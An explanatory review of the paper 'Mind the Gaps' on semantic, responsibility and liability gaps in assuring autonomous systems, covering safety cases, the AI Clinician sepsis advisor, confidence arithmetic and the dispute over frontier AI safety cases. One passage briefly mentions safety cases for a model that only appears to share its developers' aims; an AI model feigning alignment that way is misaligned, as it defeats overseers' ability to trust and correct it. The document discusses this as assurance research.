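# "Mind the Gaps": the semantic, responsibility and liability gaps in assuring the safety of autonomous systems

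## Where the paper came from and what it argues

Safety assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system, such as a reactor, a railway or an aircraft, is acceptably safe. Its methods were developed for machines whose behaviour engineers could largely specify in advance, with people taking the important decisions. These methods are poorly suited to autonomous systems, which make decisions independently of human control. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), published in the February 2020 volume of *Artificial Intelligence*, describes this mismatch as three gaps. Designers cannot completely specify what such a system should do (the semantic gap). When the system injures someone, perhaps nobody deserves the blame (the responsibility gap), and the injured person may go without compensation (the liability gap).

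"Mind the Gaps" is a conceptual analysis that draws on engineering practice, moral philosophy and English law. It includes no experiment and no attempt to measure how wide the gaps are. Two examples illustrate the reasoning: a highly automated car and a computer system that advises doctors on treating sepsis.

### Safety cases

Much of what "Mind the Gaps" proposes would end up in a document or process that engineers call a safety case. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, follow a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The Health Foundation, in *A proactive approach to safety management*, breaks it into claims, arguments and evidence.

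For the equipment that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, the top claim might be that the equipment is acceptably safe at a particular plant. The argument would divide that claim into smaller ones, perhaps one for each way a shutdown could fail, and explain why together they are enough to support the top claim. Test results, failure records and design analyses would support each smaller claim. The argument also depends on the stated setting, so part of it may not hold for the same equipment at a different plant.

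Habli and colleagues write that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale, though Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the roots of the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The Windscale fire also led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, as Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts. Parliament consolidated the early legislation in the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. According to guidance from the nuclear regulator, ONR, holders of a site licence under that Act must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety and must review their safety cases periodically.

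Regulators adopted safety cases as part of a move from rule-based to goal-based regulation. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets the goals and the operator chooses how to meet them. The reasoning is that the people who build and run a dangerous plant are best placed to know how to make it safe, and that detailed rules would lag behind a fast-changing industry. The operator must then convince the regulator that the chosen means are sufficient, which is the purpose of the safety case. Offshore oil and gas took up the approach after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The approach is attractive for machine learning because the technology is so new that it has few settled rules.

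It is harder to establish whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, judged the evidence for their value to be poor, since it consists mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. They also acknowledge that a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan. The same doubt applies to any proposal to improve the assurance of autonomous systems by putting more into the safety case.

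### York and the six authors

The University of York's High Integrity Systems Research Group, led by the software engineer John McDermid, did much to shape the modern safety case. In the 1990s the group developed Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram in which goals branch into smaller goals and end in evidence. Until then engineers had written their safety arguments almost entirely in prose, which was often unclear and badly structured, according to the university's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*.

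In November 2017 the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds engineering safety, announced a £12 million programme on robots and autonomous systems, with £10 million from the foundation and £2 million from York. The university said one reason for the programme was that some of the organisations advancing the technology were unfamiliar with established safety engineering (University of York, 2017). McDermid led the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which ran from 2018 to 2023 and partly funded *Mind the Gaps*. Its successor is the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10 million partnership between the same two bodies.

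McDermid and Ibrahim Habli, both of York's computer science department, wrote the paper with four people from outside their field or university. Simon Burton was an engineer at Robert Bosch GmbH, the German car-parts maker, and Tom Lawton was an intensive-care doctor at Bradford Royal Infirmary. The paper's driving and sepsis examples come from their fields. Phillip Morgan, of York Law School, had already published on vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers legally responsible for wrongs their employees commit. Zoe Porter was a philosopher at York. In the doctoral thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) lists *Mind the Gaps* among the places where early versions of the material appeared, and adds that the thesis develops the position further.

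### Three older ideas

Each discipline brought a problem that its own specialists had already noticed. The semantic gap came from car engineering. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers refine safety requirements in phases and must argue in each phase that the requirements are correct and complete. Bergenhem and colleagues (2015), in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that automated driving makes this harder, partly because the definition of the task is partly implicit. A human driver knows a great deal about driving that no engineer has had to write down. Bergenhem and colleagues called the result an increasing semantic gap and recommended that the standard prescribe further levels of refinement. Burton and colleagues applied the term to autonomous systems in general. They were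 less hopeful that a specification could be completed, and they hold that a complete specification of the surroundings is impossible for driving in cities.

The philosophical idea of a "responsibility gap" predates the paper. Andreas Matthias introduced it in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, so assigning responsibility in the usual ways would offend our sense of justice.

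Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, applied this to safety engineering. They divided the loss of control into two parts: engineers lose some control over what a system can do, since it may learn new behaviour, and some understanding of how it reaches a decision. In a car, the first part concerns giving the system the ability to overtake, and the second concerns understanding how it will use that ability. They argued that delegating a task to a human or a machine opens some gap of this kind, but that delegating to an autonomous system widens it substantially.

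Their account also explains why ordinary certification works poorly for systems that keep learning. A regulator who has examined the first vehicle of a conventional type can expect the thousandth to behave the same way. Copies of a learning system may come to behave differently as they process different data, and engineers may then be unable to tell a design error from a learning error. Porter and colleagues expressly made no claims about the law, but they noted that civil law, unlike most moral thinking, sometimes holds people liable without fault.

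The remaining problem is legal, and it arises because a machine is not a legal person. It has no legal duties to breach, and nobody can sue it. If an employee carelessly injures a stranger while working, the stranger has a claim against the employee and usually against the employer too. If a machine doing the same job causes the same injury, there may be no legal wrong at all. Lawyers had been asking for some years whether robots should become legal persons. Burton and colleagues rejected full personhood, since a machine that can be sued could presumably also own property and bring lawsuits, but they shared the concern that had prompted the question.

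### The three gaps and their common causes

Burton and colleagues define all three gaps in the same form: the "normal conditions" for something are missing. For the semantic gap it is a complete specification of what the system is meant to do, for the responsibility gap the moral responsibility of some human being for a harm, and for the liability gap compensation for the victim. They also describe each gap more concretely:

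- The semantic gap is the difference between people's implicit intentions for the system and the explicit specification from which engineers build it.
- The responsibility gap is the difference between having a part in causing an outcome and having the robust control over it that makes a person morally accountable.
- The liability gap is the risk that the victim, rather than a manufacturer, operator or user, bears the loss.

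The phrase "normal conditions" makes these claims weaker than they may sound. Even if the usual grounds for blaming anyone are missing in a typical case, there can still be good grounds in a particular one. Burton and colleagues say that negligent ignorance is no excuse, so a manufacturer who skipped obvious tests remains open to blame. A doctor who carelessly follows a computer's bad advice can also still be liable. At one point they make a stronger claim, that responsibility for what an autonomous system does may not be ascribable "even in principle" to its manufacturer, operator or user. The "may" is needed because they show how the usual grounds weaken, but not that they always disappear.

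"Mind the Gaps" traces all three gaps to the same three root causes. The first is the operational domain, the conditions in which the system has to work. A city street or a hospital ward is too varied to describe in full, and it keeps changing after the designers have finished. The second is the system itself, whose internal workings are hard to understand and which may change as it learns. The third is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. A designer who removes the human decision-maker has to specify matters that used to rest on that person's interpretation and moral judgement, and the people who remain may have to switch from acting to watching. Engineers have always had trouble making a specification match what users want, and they use reviews and field tests to catch mismatches. The paper argues that the three root causes make this difficulty much worse.

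A summary table at the end of the paper compares the gaps. Its main entries follow, with "manufacturer" covering everyone from programmers to the company itself.

| | Semantic gap | Responsibility gap | Liability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it arises | Design phase | All phases | All phases |
| Whom it concerns | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, operator and user | Manufacturer, operator and user |
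| What is at risk | Nobody has specified acceptable safety fully | Nobody is morally accountable for harm | The victim bears the loss |

The first entry is narrower than the paper's text, which describes the semantic gap as an ongoing problem. There, manufacturers are expected to amend specifications after deployment, once they have seen how a system behaves in use. The text's broader description is better, because a street that changes after a car goes on sale can make an adequate specification inadequate.

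The semantic gap also helps produce the other two. If a manufacturer cannot state fully how a car should behave when something blocks its lane, it may neither have intended the car's eventual manoeuvre nor been able to foresee it. Blame ordinarily requires some control and knowledge, so an incomplete specification weakens the grounds for blaming the manufacturer. Burton and colleagues limit their proposals on responsibility to this part of the problem, which begins in design.

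Incomplete specifications also make it harder for victims to get compensation, because they make unforeseen harm more likely, and a victim who sues for negligence has to show, among other things, that harm of that type was foreseeable. Suing the manufacturer is also difficult if the dangerous behaviour developed only after the product left the manufacturer.

The liability gap does not depend on the semantic gap. Even a simple machine with a perfect specification would lack legal personality, and replacing an employee with it would still remove the victim's claim against the employer for that employee's wrong. The summary table obscures this difference by listing the same three root causes under every gap. In the legal argument, the liability gap arises mainly from the transfer of decisions to the machine, and complexity then makes the remaining claims harder to win.

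### What the gaps are for

The paper's central claim is that measures against each gap can inform safety assurance. Suppose engineers, lawyers and people with practical experience agree on what a car should do in a borderline situation. Their agreement makes the specification more complete, gives the manufacturer a decision to answer for, and helps settle how much residual risk (the risk that remains after all reduction measures) people should accept. A safety case needs this judgement about acceptable risk, which engineering alone cannot supply.

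Burton and colleagues recommend that the disciplines work together at three stages. When developers define the operational domain, they should account for legal and ethical expectations, including different cultures' attitudes to risk. When they design and test the system, they should look for situations in which it cannot respond acceptably, and then change the design or restrict where the system may operate. After an accident, the same disciplines should analyse what happened and who should be held responsible. Burton and colleagues want this collaboration to be continual, so that each round narrows the semantic gap a little further.

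"Mind the Gaps" also proposes that the writers of a safety case record in it how they identified the gaps and what they did to control them, including where moral and legal responsibility passes between manufacturer, operator and user. The paper calls this and its other longer-term proposals "largely aspirational", and leaves trying its suggestions on real systems to future work.

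## Specifying safe behaviour, from the 2020 case studies to the safety cases of 2026

Engineers cannot write a rule for everything a self-driving car will meet in a city. Machine learning appears to avoid this problem because engineers can train a neural network on many labelled images instead of describing a pedestrian in words. But the network may classify almost identical images very differently, as Burton and colleagues illustrate with two consecutive video frames that look the same to a person. The network may rate an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian in the first frame, then 26% likely to be a human being and 67% likely to be a road sign in the second.

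Learning from data moves the difficulty from writing a specification to showing that the learned behaviour matches what the engineers intended. A reviewer can read a written rule and object to it, but a trained network contains no such rule. Engineers have to infer from its behaviour whether it has learned what they meant by "pedestrian", and they can test only a sample of the situations it will encounter on a street.

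### Making the task smaller

Most of the remedies that Burton and colleagues describe reduce what the machine has to do. Developers can confine a car to mapped parts of a city, or to certain stretches of highway in limited weather conditions and without overtaking. They can keep a human supervisor, or have the car stop at the roadside when a situation is ambiguous. They can also rely less on machine learning by adding other kinds of sensor and checking the network's output for plausibility, though this adds components and cost. Burton and colleagues expect developers to relax the limits gradually as evidence accumulates.

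Each limit takes away some of what the car was meant to do. A car that may not overtake has to stay behind a slow lorry, and a car confined to one district cannot take a passenger across the city. The limits narrow the semantic gap without eliminating it, because a work crew can still block a mapped road overnight. Stopping at the roadside helps only if the car detects that the situation is ambiguous.

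### The AI Clinician

The medical example is the AI Clinician, a system that only gives advice, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and add vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, but they disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

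As Burton and colleagues describe it, the system works in four-hour steps, using 48 variables from the patient's electronic record to assign the patient to one of 750 states. For each state it recommends one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible combinations. The lowest level of each is zero and the other four are dose ranges. Its developers trained it on past patients' records using reinforcement learning, a technique in which software learns which actions lead to higher rewards. In general it recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than those patients received.

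The AI Clinician is based on a Markov decision process, in which the probability of reaching the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. Two patients in the same state therefore get the same recommendation, even if one has been recovering all day and the other has been getting worse. Doctors combine the patient's history, a physical examination and the recorded numbers, but the AI Clinician has only the recorded numbers.

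Burton and colleagues note that the electronic record cannot capture "insensible" fluid losses, such as those through the skin and breath. They warn that the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor could tell is already waterlogged. Their example is slightly odd, because unrecorded losses alone would leave a patient drier than the record suggests. Their general point still holds, because a doctor at the bedside may notice errors in the recorded fluid balance, in either direction, that the system cannot detect.

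The semantic gap here is between the intended goal, curing the patient, and what the software is designed to do, which is choose actions likely to lead to higher-scoring states. Reducing the medical problem to 48 numbers and a memoryless model makes the system easier to build and explain, but it also widens the gap.

Testing the advice is also difficult. The most direct test would be to follow it for some patients, give others standard care and compare the results. That could harm patients if the advice is bad, and doctors may refuse to take part when they consider a recommendation unwise. The developers therefore used "off-policy" evaluation, which estimates how good the system's choices would have been from records of the treatment doctors gave. To make the comparison, they had to represent the doctors as memoryless decision-makers too, so the test relies partly on the same simplification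 that casts doubt on the system.

Leaving the final decision to a doctor is only a partial safeguard. Busy doctors may come to accept the system's recommendations without question, in which case the system is in effect making the decision. If doctors work out their own answer every time, the system saves them little effort.

### Turning a habit into a requirement

Doctors tend to make only small changes to a patient's doses from one period to the next. Burton and colleagues noted that this inertia may be a good thing and that the AI Clinician would lack it unless someone programmed it in. A year later, Tom Lawton, the doctor who co-wrote "Mind the Gaps", and four York researchers took up this problem in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021). They identified a sudden change of vasopressor dose as a major clinical hazard, meaning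 a situation that could harm the patient if nobody controls it.

Jia and colleagues used a different, previously published reinforcement-learning model for the same treatments. Before changing it, they worked out how a hospital would use it. In their workflow, the doctor proposes doses, sees the model's recommendation and then makes the final decision. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. Having the doctor propose doses first lets researchers see how much the recommendation changes the doctor's mind, and so whether doctors are deferring to the model too readily. Jia and colleagues would drop the initial proposal once an evaluation had justified trust in the model.

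Jia and colleagues derived safety requirements from the workflow. They then redesigned the model to meet the requirements on sudden dose changes, evaluated the new version and presented the evidence in a safety case. In effect, they turned an unwritten habit of good doctors into something engineers could specify and check. These requirements also avoid much of the testing problem, because abrupt dose changes can be found in the model's recommendations without giving anyone the drug. This does not show whether patients would recover more often, and they present their work as preparation for a pilot study or clinical trial.

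The detailed evidence in their safety case covers only this hazard. Other unwritten habits may matter just as much, and somebody has to notice each one before it can become a requirement. The method is organised around hazards and safety requirements, which are standard tools of safety engineering, and does not depend on the vocabulary of the three gaps.

Researchers later applied the University of York's AMLAS method to the AI Clinician itself, according to York's *Rewards and reprimands*. AMLAS is a procedure for building a safety argument about a machine-learning component, from its safety requirements and training data through to deployment. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used the AI Clinician as the case study in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Their team included three of the system's original developers.

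### From a semantic gap to assurance uncertainty

Simon Burton, first author of "Mind the Gaps", has made the most direct use of the semantic gap since 2020. By 2022 Burton had moved to the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich, and the work was shifting its focus from what designers fail to specify to what a safety case fails to establish. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argued that semantic gaps leave engineers without adequate criteria for acceptable safety and reduce confidence that a safety case reflects how safe the system is. The IKS slides *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023) list responsibility gaps, liability gaps and "safety assurance gaps" as consequences of semantic gaps.

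Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, gave the name "assurance uncertainty" to a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. They quote the definition of the semantic gap from "Mind the Gaps", repeat the three causes it gives, and treat the gap as one source of assurance uncertainty.

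Their account starts from a kind of contract. Let *i* be any input that the system might receive, such as a camera image, and let *M*(*i*) be the model's output. *A* stands for the assumptions about where and how the system operates, and *G* for what the output must guarantee. Ideally, whenever *A* holds, *G* holds too. No realistic model achieves this, so Burton and Herd ask only that it hold often enough:

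Pr( *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) | *A*(*i*) ) ≥ *AC*

The left side is the probability that the model meets its requirements, given that the assumptions hold and inputs occur as often as they do in real use. *AC* is the acceptance criterion, the success rate that people have agreed is safe enough.

Nobody can measure the left side directly, so engineers count successes in a finite set of tests, which may not contain each kind of input in its real proportion. They also usually measure something more convenient than the guarantee, such as how many pedestrians the network detects when the guarantee is that the car will not hit any. Assurance uncertainty concerns the unknown difference between the measured rate and the real one.

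Statistics can be used to estimate how much a result might vary across samples of the same kind, but cannot alone establish whether that was the right kind of sample. Burton and Herd conclude that a safety argument needs qualitative reasoning as well as numbers, and that engineers must keep refining the argument after deployment. They also recognise that people may disagree about acceptable behaviour. Such disagreement leaves *G* and *AC* themselves unsettled, and better measurement does not help with that part of the semantic gap.

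### What a test result is worth

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, tried to quantify some of this uncertainty. They trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and focused on construction signs, which would prompt an automated car on a highway to hand control back to its driver. The network recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, or 98%.

Herd and Burton used subjective logic, which divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After *r* successes and *s* failures, belief, disbelief and uncertainty are *r*, *s* and 2, each divided by *r* + *s* + 2, so uncertainty shrinks as tests accumulate. If the evidence is open to doubt, the method multiplies belief and disbelief by the degree of trust in the evidence and adds the remainder to uncertainty.

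For the construction signs, the 95% interval had a lower end of 95.6% when it accounted only for the small number of images. Doubt about how well the network's stated probabilities matched its actual results lowered this to 94%, the most that Herd and Burton recommended assuming. Even this figure depends on test images that cover almost every relevant combination of conditions, such as fog at night on a wet road. In their calculations, the lower end fell to 91% when the images covered 99% of the combinations, and to 70% when they covered 90%.

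A larger set of tests shows the effect more clearly. Suppose a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a success rate of 99.5%. Engineers put 99.5% trust in the test labels, since some may be wrong, and 99% trust in the tests being representative of real conditions. The estimate in the last column is belief plus half of the uncertainty, as the method usually assumes when nothing favours either answer.

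| Evidence taken into account | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% |
| With doubt about the labels | 0.98998 | 0.00497 | 0.00505 | 99.25% |
| With doubt about representativeness as well | 0.98008 | 0.00493 | 0.01500 | 98.76% |

The estimate falls by less than one percentage point, but its 95% interval widens from about 99.4–99.6% for the test results alone to about 96.3–99.9% when both doubts are included. If the target is 98%, the estimate still meets it, but the lower end of the interval does not.

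The final uncertainty is about the same as 131 fully trusted tests would give. Running another 40,000 tests of the same kind would hardly change it, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels and the choice of tests. The useful next step is to check the labels and look for conditions the tests don't cover.

The precise figures call for caution because they depend on the chosen levels of trust and on how the method divides the uncertainty. Assigning nine-tenths of the uncertainty to success instead of half would raise the estimate from 98.76% to 99.36%. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to check how well such results capture the real statistical uncertainty. The method is more convincing for finding the weakest evidence than for deciding whether a system has passed.

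In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti look for extensions to conventional methods that could bring autonomous systems closer to the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They want to close "gaps in assurance", so "gap" now refers mainly to weaknesses in the safety argument.

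### Updating the safety case

"Mind the Gaps" had anticipated that the first version of a safety case would often be wrong. Burton and colleagues proposed recording the gaps in the safety case and using data from the system in operation to check whether the original argument still held. Machine learning would process the data and show where the developers needed to act. Eventually the safety case might change along with the evidence. They thought this would be most practical for the semantic gap and cited an early trial of the idea in treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after chest surgery.

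*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) develops a similar idea with the arithmetic described above. Its example is a cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in tests before deployment, a detection rate of 95.66%. The sample is large enough to leave an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so the method adds further uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data. Confidence in the safety argument can then change while the system is running.

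Monitoring of this kind depends on what the system records. A car that fails to detect a cone may leave no record of the failure unless another sensor or a person detects the cone. Operational data from the AI Clinician would not show fluid losses that nobody had entered. Monitoring can correct wrong expectations about things the designers thought to measure, but it is much less effective for things they did not.

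### The BIG argument

The York group's broadest recent proposal for AI safety cases is the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of 2025. Habli and colleagues divide a safety case into four connected arguments. One covers ethics, including trade-offs between safety and other values such as fairness. Another covers the whole system in which the AI operates, including its monitoring and human oversight. The other two cover general-purpose AI models and models trained for a specific purpose.

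Sepsis treatment illustrates why the parts need to connect. If a doctor is concerned that the software may recommend a vasopressor for someone with high blood pressure, the engineers have a reason to penalise the model for such recommendations during training. The safety case should let a reader trace the doctor's concern to the training penalty.

The BIG argument has much in common with the proposals of 2020. Both combine ethics and engineering in one argument and expect affected people to have a say in which risks are acceptable. But none of the BIG argument's four component arguments documents the three gaps, and Habli and colleagues build them mainly on York's later assurance methods, including AMLAS. Although Habli and McDermid helped to write "Mind the Gaps", the introduction to the BIG argument cites it only in passing, when mentioning the greater autonomy of AI systems. The similarity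 probably comes more from shared researchers and a shared tradition than from direct use of the gaps.

### The dispute over frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers have also been writing safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Joshua Clymer, Marie Davidsen Buhl and their respective colleagues published influential proposals in 2024, and Benjamin Hilton and colleagues published another in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a research programme on them.

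Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that frontier AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas in established industries a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. In their view, frontier AI safety cases treat a model as safe because its developer has tested it and found no serious problem. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, not merely because it did not crash in tests.

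They also find faults in how safety cases are constructed. In one template, the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They criticise Hilton and colleagues for proposing a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because problems may arise from how the stages interact.

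The approach that they criticise has a good defence. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot describe its operational domain, because millions of people may use it for purposes that nobody has listed. Buhl and colleagues describe one answer, which they call an inability argument. If tests show that a model cannot carry out a catastrophic task at all, the developer need not foresee every setting in which someone might ask it to. The aircraft comparison also has limits. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training rather than specifying them beforehand. Good decisions during development are therefore weaker evidence than they would be for an aircraft engine, and the argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Release is also a natural point for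 a decision, since a developer can still hold the model back. Clymer and colleagues openly chose to focus on release and said that others could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training.

An inability argument works only while the model cannot do the dangerous task. Once it can, its developer has to show that safeguards will hold and that the model will not misuse the ability. The history of its training then becomes much more relevant, and the call for evidence from the whole of a model's life is strongest for such models. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case of this kind for two dangers: a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The sketch covers development, deployment and later monitoring, but leaves many of the results as "X%", so it shows how a developer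 could organise the evidence but not that the evidence would be good enough.

Two of the three critics, Habli and Morgan, also co-wrote "Mind the Gaps". They cite it once, as an example of engineering research in the field, but do not use its three gaps. Yet the semantic gap describes part of the dispute well, because a general-purpose model is an extreme case of a system whose makers cannot say in advance everything it should do.

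Both kinds of safety case also have to state how much confidence their claims deserve. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims, for instance that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and suggests expressing confidence in the main claim as a probability. For frontier AI, that number would be even harder to defend than the one for the 40,000 tests, because it would depend on how well the tests represent what future attackers will try, and attackers can change their methods after seeing what the developer has tested.

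## Moral blame for harm, from the 2020 argument to later models of responsibility

Even a system with a sound safety case will sometimes injure someone, because a safety case accepts some residual risk. People then want to know whether anyone deserves the blame. "Mind the Gaps" treats this as a moral question, separate from the legal one. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if two conditions hold. The control condition requires enough control over the action for it to reflect the person's intentions or desires. The epistemic condition requires relevant knowledge of the action and its likely consequences.
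2. People who hand decisions to an autonomous system give up direct control over what it does, so its actions may not reflect their intentions.
3. The system is opaque and its surroundings are unpredictable, so people often cannot foresee its actions or explain them afterwards.
4. People may therefore help to cause a harm through such a system without anyone deserving blame for it.

Burton and colleagues trace the two conditions back to Aristotle. The epistemic condition does not excuse negligent ignorance.

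Control and knowledge come in degrees, and blame may too. Someone with a little control may deserve a little blame, which would make the responsibility gap partial rather than complete.

### The car maker and the doctor

For a car maker, an incomplete specification makes both conditions harder to meet, since the car may do things that the maker neither intended nor foresaw. The epistemic condition is also difficult because the maker may not know what the car ought to do where a human driver would use moral judgement. More testing can show what the car will do, but it is not much help with this question.

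The gap is narrower for a doctor who takes advice from the AI Clinician, because the doctor still decides on the dose. A doctor who can see that a patient already has too much fluid and gives more anyway meets both conditions. A doctor is harder to blame if they had no reason to doubt the advice and could not check how the software reached it. The designers may not have known what good advice would be. Burton and colleagues point out that best practice in sepsis depends partly on how doctors and nurses work together, and has been moving gradually from fluids towards vasopressors.

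### Why the trolley problem is a poor guide

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and its driver can steer it onto a track where it will kill one. Many writers have asked what a self-driving car should do when faced with a similar choice.

Burton and colleagues consider the comparison unhelpful to designers. Engineers would make the car drive cautiously enough to avoid such a choice rather than specify it, and would have the car reduce the energy of the impact if a crash became unavoidable. A German government commission on automated driving also recommended in 2017 that designers avoid dilemmas. The thought experiment also holds everything else equal, while on a real street small differences affect which action is right, and nobody can list them all in advance.

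These are good reasons not to build a car around rare, dramatic choices, but designers still have to trade one person's safety against another's whenever they decide how cautiously a car should drive. Braking hard for a pedestrian, for example, increases the danger to a motorcyclist behind.

### Reflective equilibrium at a solid line

For more realistic dilemmas, Burton and colleagues recommend reflective equilibrium, a method they take mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. Participants start with judgements about particular cases, compare them with their moral principles and factual beliefs, and revise any of these until they fit together acceptably. They would understand the technology, know city driving and have nothing to gain from the outcome, and would work with the designers. Lawyers could also join them.

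One of the paper's examples is a car that must cross a solid line to pass an obstacle. Burton and colleagues do not work through the example, so the following illustration of how the method might apply uses invented figures.

A parked van blocks the car's lane, and passing it would mean crossing a solid line. The team first judges that the car should go round it, as most drivers would, because stopping would hold up traffic and might cause a rear-end collision. This conflicts with a principle some members hold, that an automated car should never break a traffic rule. A lawyer explains that the line is there to protect oncoming traffic and that some countries allow exceptions. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe. The team revises the principle so that the car may cross the line only if this does not endanger the people the line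 protects.

The engineers then work out whether the car can tell when that is so. At 20 km/h it would spend 7.2 seconds in the oncoming lane and travel 40 metres. A vehicle approaching at 50 km/h would cover 100 metres in that time, so the car needs at least 140 metres of clear road. Its sensors are reliable up to 150 metres, which is just enough. But if the other driver were speeding at 70 km/h, the car would need 180 metres.

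The team therefore revises its first judgement as well, and allows the manoeuvre only on streets with a 30 km/h limit, where the sensors can cope even with someone driving at 50. The resulting specification allows the car to cross the line at 20 km/h if:

- the obstacle is stationary and is not part of a queue;
- the speed limit is 30 km/h or lower;
- the sensors have an unobstructed view of 150 metres of oncoming lane, and it is empty.

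Otherwise the car stops, turns on its hazard lights and calls a remote operator. The team has accepted that the car will sometimes get stuck on faster roads.

Burton and colleagues suggest using simulation to find such cases, for example by searching for situations in which harm is likely whatever the car does. Engineers could replay each situation with different speeds and distances, and use the agreed answers as reference cases. Burton and colleagues would also use reflective equilibrium, with representatives of as many affected groups as possible, to decide whether to accept the whole safety case.

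They acknowledge three limits. The method does not cover responsibility for harm resulting from events after the design phase. It needs firm management to keep up with the technology. Ideally regulators would oversee it, which would be a big change for most of them. A further problem is that people who share a blind spot can reach a coherent agreement and still be wrong.

It is also unclear how much responsibility a better specification creates. Suppose the car follows the new rule and hits a child who steps out on the far side of the road. The manufacturer chose the manoeuvre and knew that it carried some risk, so people can reasonably ask it for a justification, but if the justification is good, the manufacturer may not deserve blame. If the car instead crosses the line because its network failed to detect an oncoming motorcycle, nobody intended that manoeuvre, and the specification does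 little to show who is to blame, even though the method has improved the design.

### Blame for releasing the system

One objection is that the manufacturer did control the decision to put an unpredictable car on the road. We blame drunk drivers even if they were too drunk to control the car, because they chose to drink and then drive. Perhaps we can trace blame for an autonomous system's actions back to an earlier choice in the same way.

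Porter developed such an answer in the 2021 thesis, which focuses on harms that nobody foresaw. In one of its invented cases, a care home uses robots to help residents stand up. The developers worked with physical therapists to make the robots safe, and the robots adapt to each resident's preferences. One day a resident expresses a preference in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. This combination makes the robot pull too hard and injure the resident's shoulders and wrists.

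Porter argues that such a harm is morally attributable to the people who delegated the task to the robot, even though they had lost control of it and could not foresee what it would do. These people include those who chose to use the robot and those who designed and approved it. Whether they also deserve blame depends on how they decided to delegate the task. They deserve it if they were negligent, but also if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the robot's purpose did not justify imposing that risk on others.

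This is stricter than the 2020 argument, because carefully estimating how likely and severe an accident might be is no longer enough to avoid blame. But it does not guarantee that someone will be blameworthy. If the robots spared residents and staff a good deal of pain and the risk was very small, the decision to use them may have been right. The care home and the developers would still have to explain themselves to the resident, but they might not deserve blame.

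### The sceptics

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, questioned when responsibility gaps are supposed to occur. Königs defined a gap as a case where an autonomous system's autonomy means that nobody can justly be blamed for what it does. If an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders, the engineer is to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. The same is true of anyone who acts recklessly or maliciously.

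Believers in the gap therefore have to either claim that a system's autonomy excuses careless people, which is implausible, or say which other conduct it excuses, which Königs thinks they have not done. Königs also doubts that the gaps would matter much. Careless people can still be blamed, so people still have a reason to be careful, contrary to the usual worry that they will take less care if they cannot be blamed.

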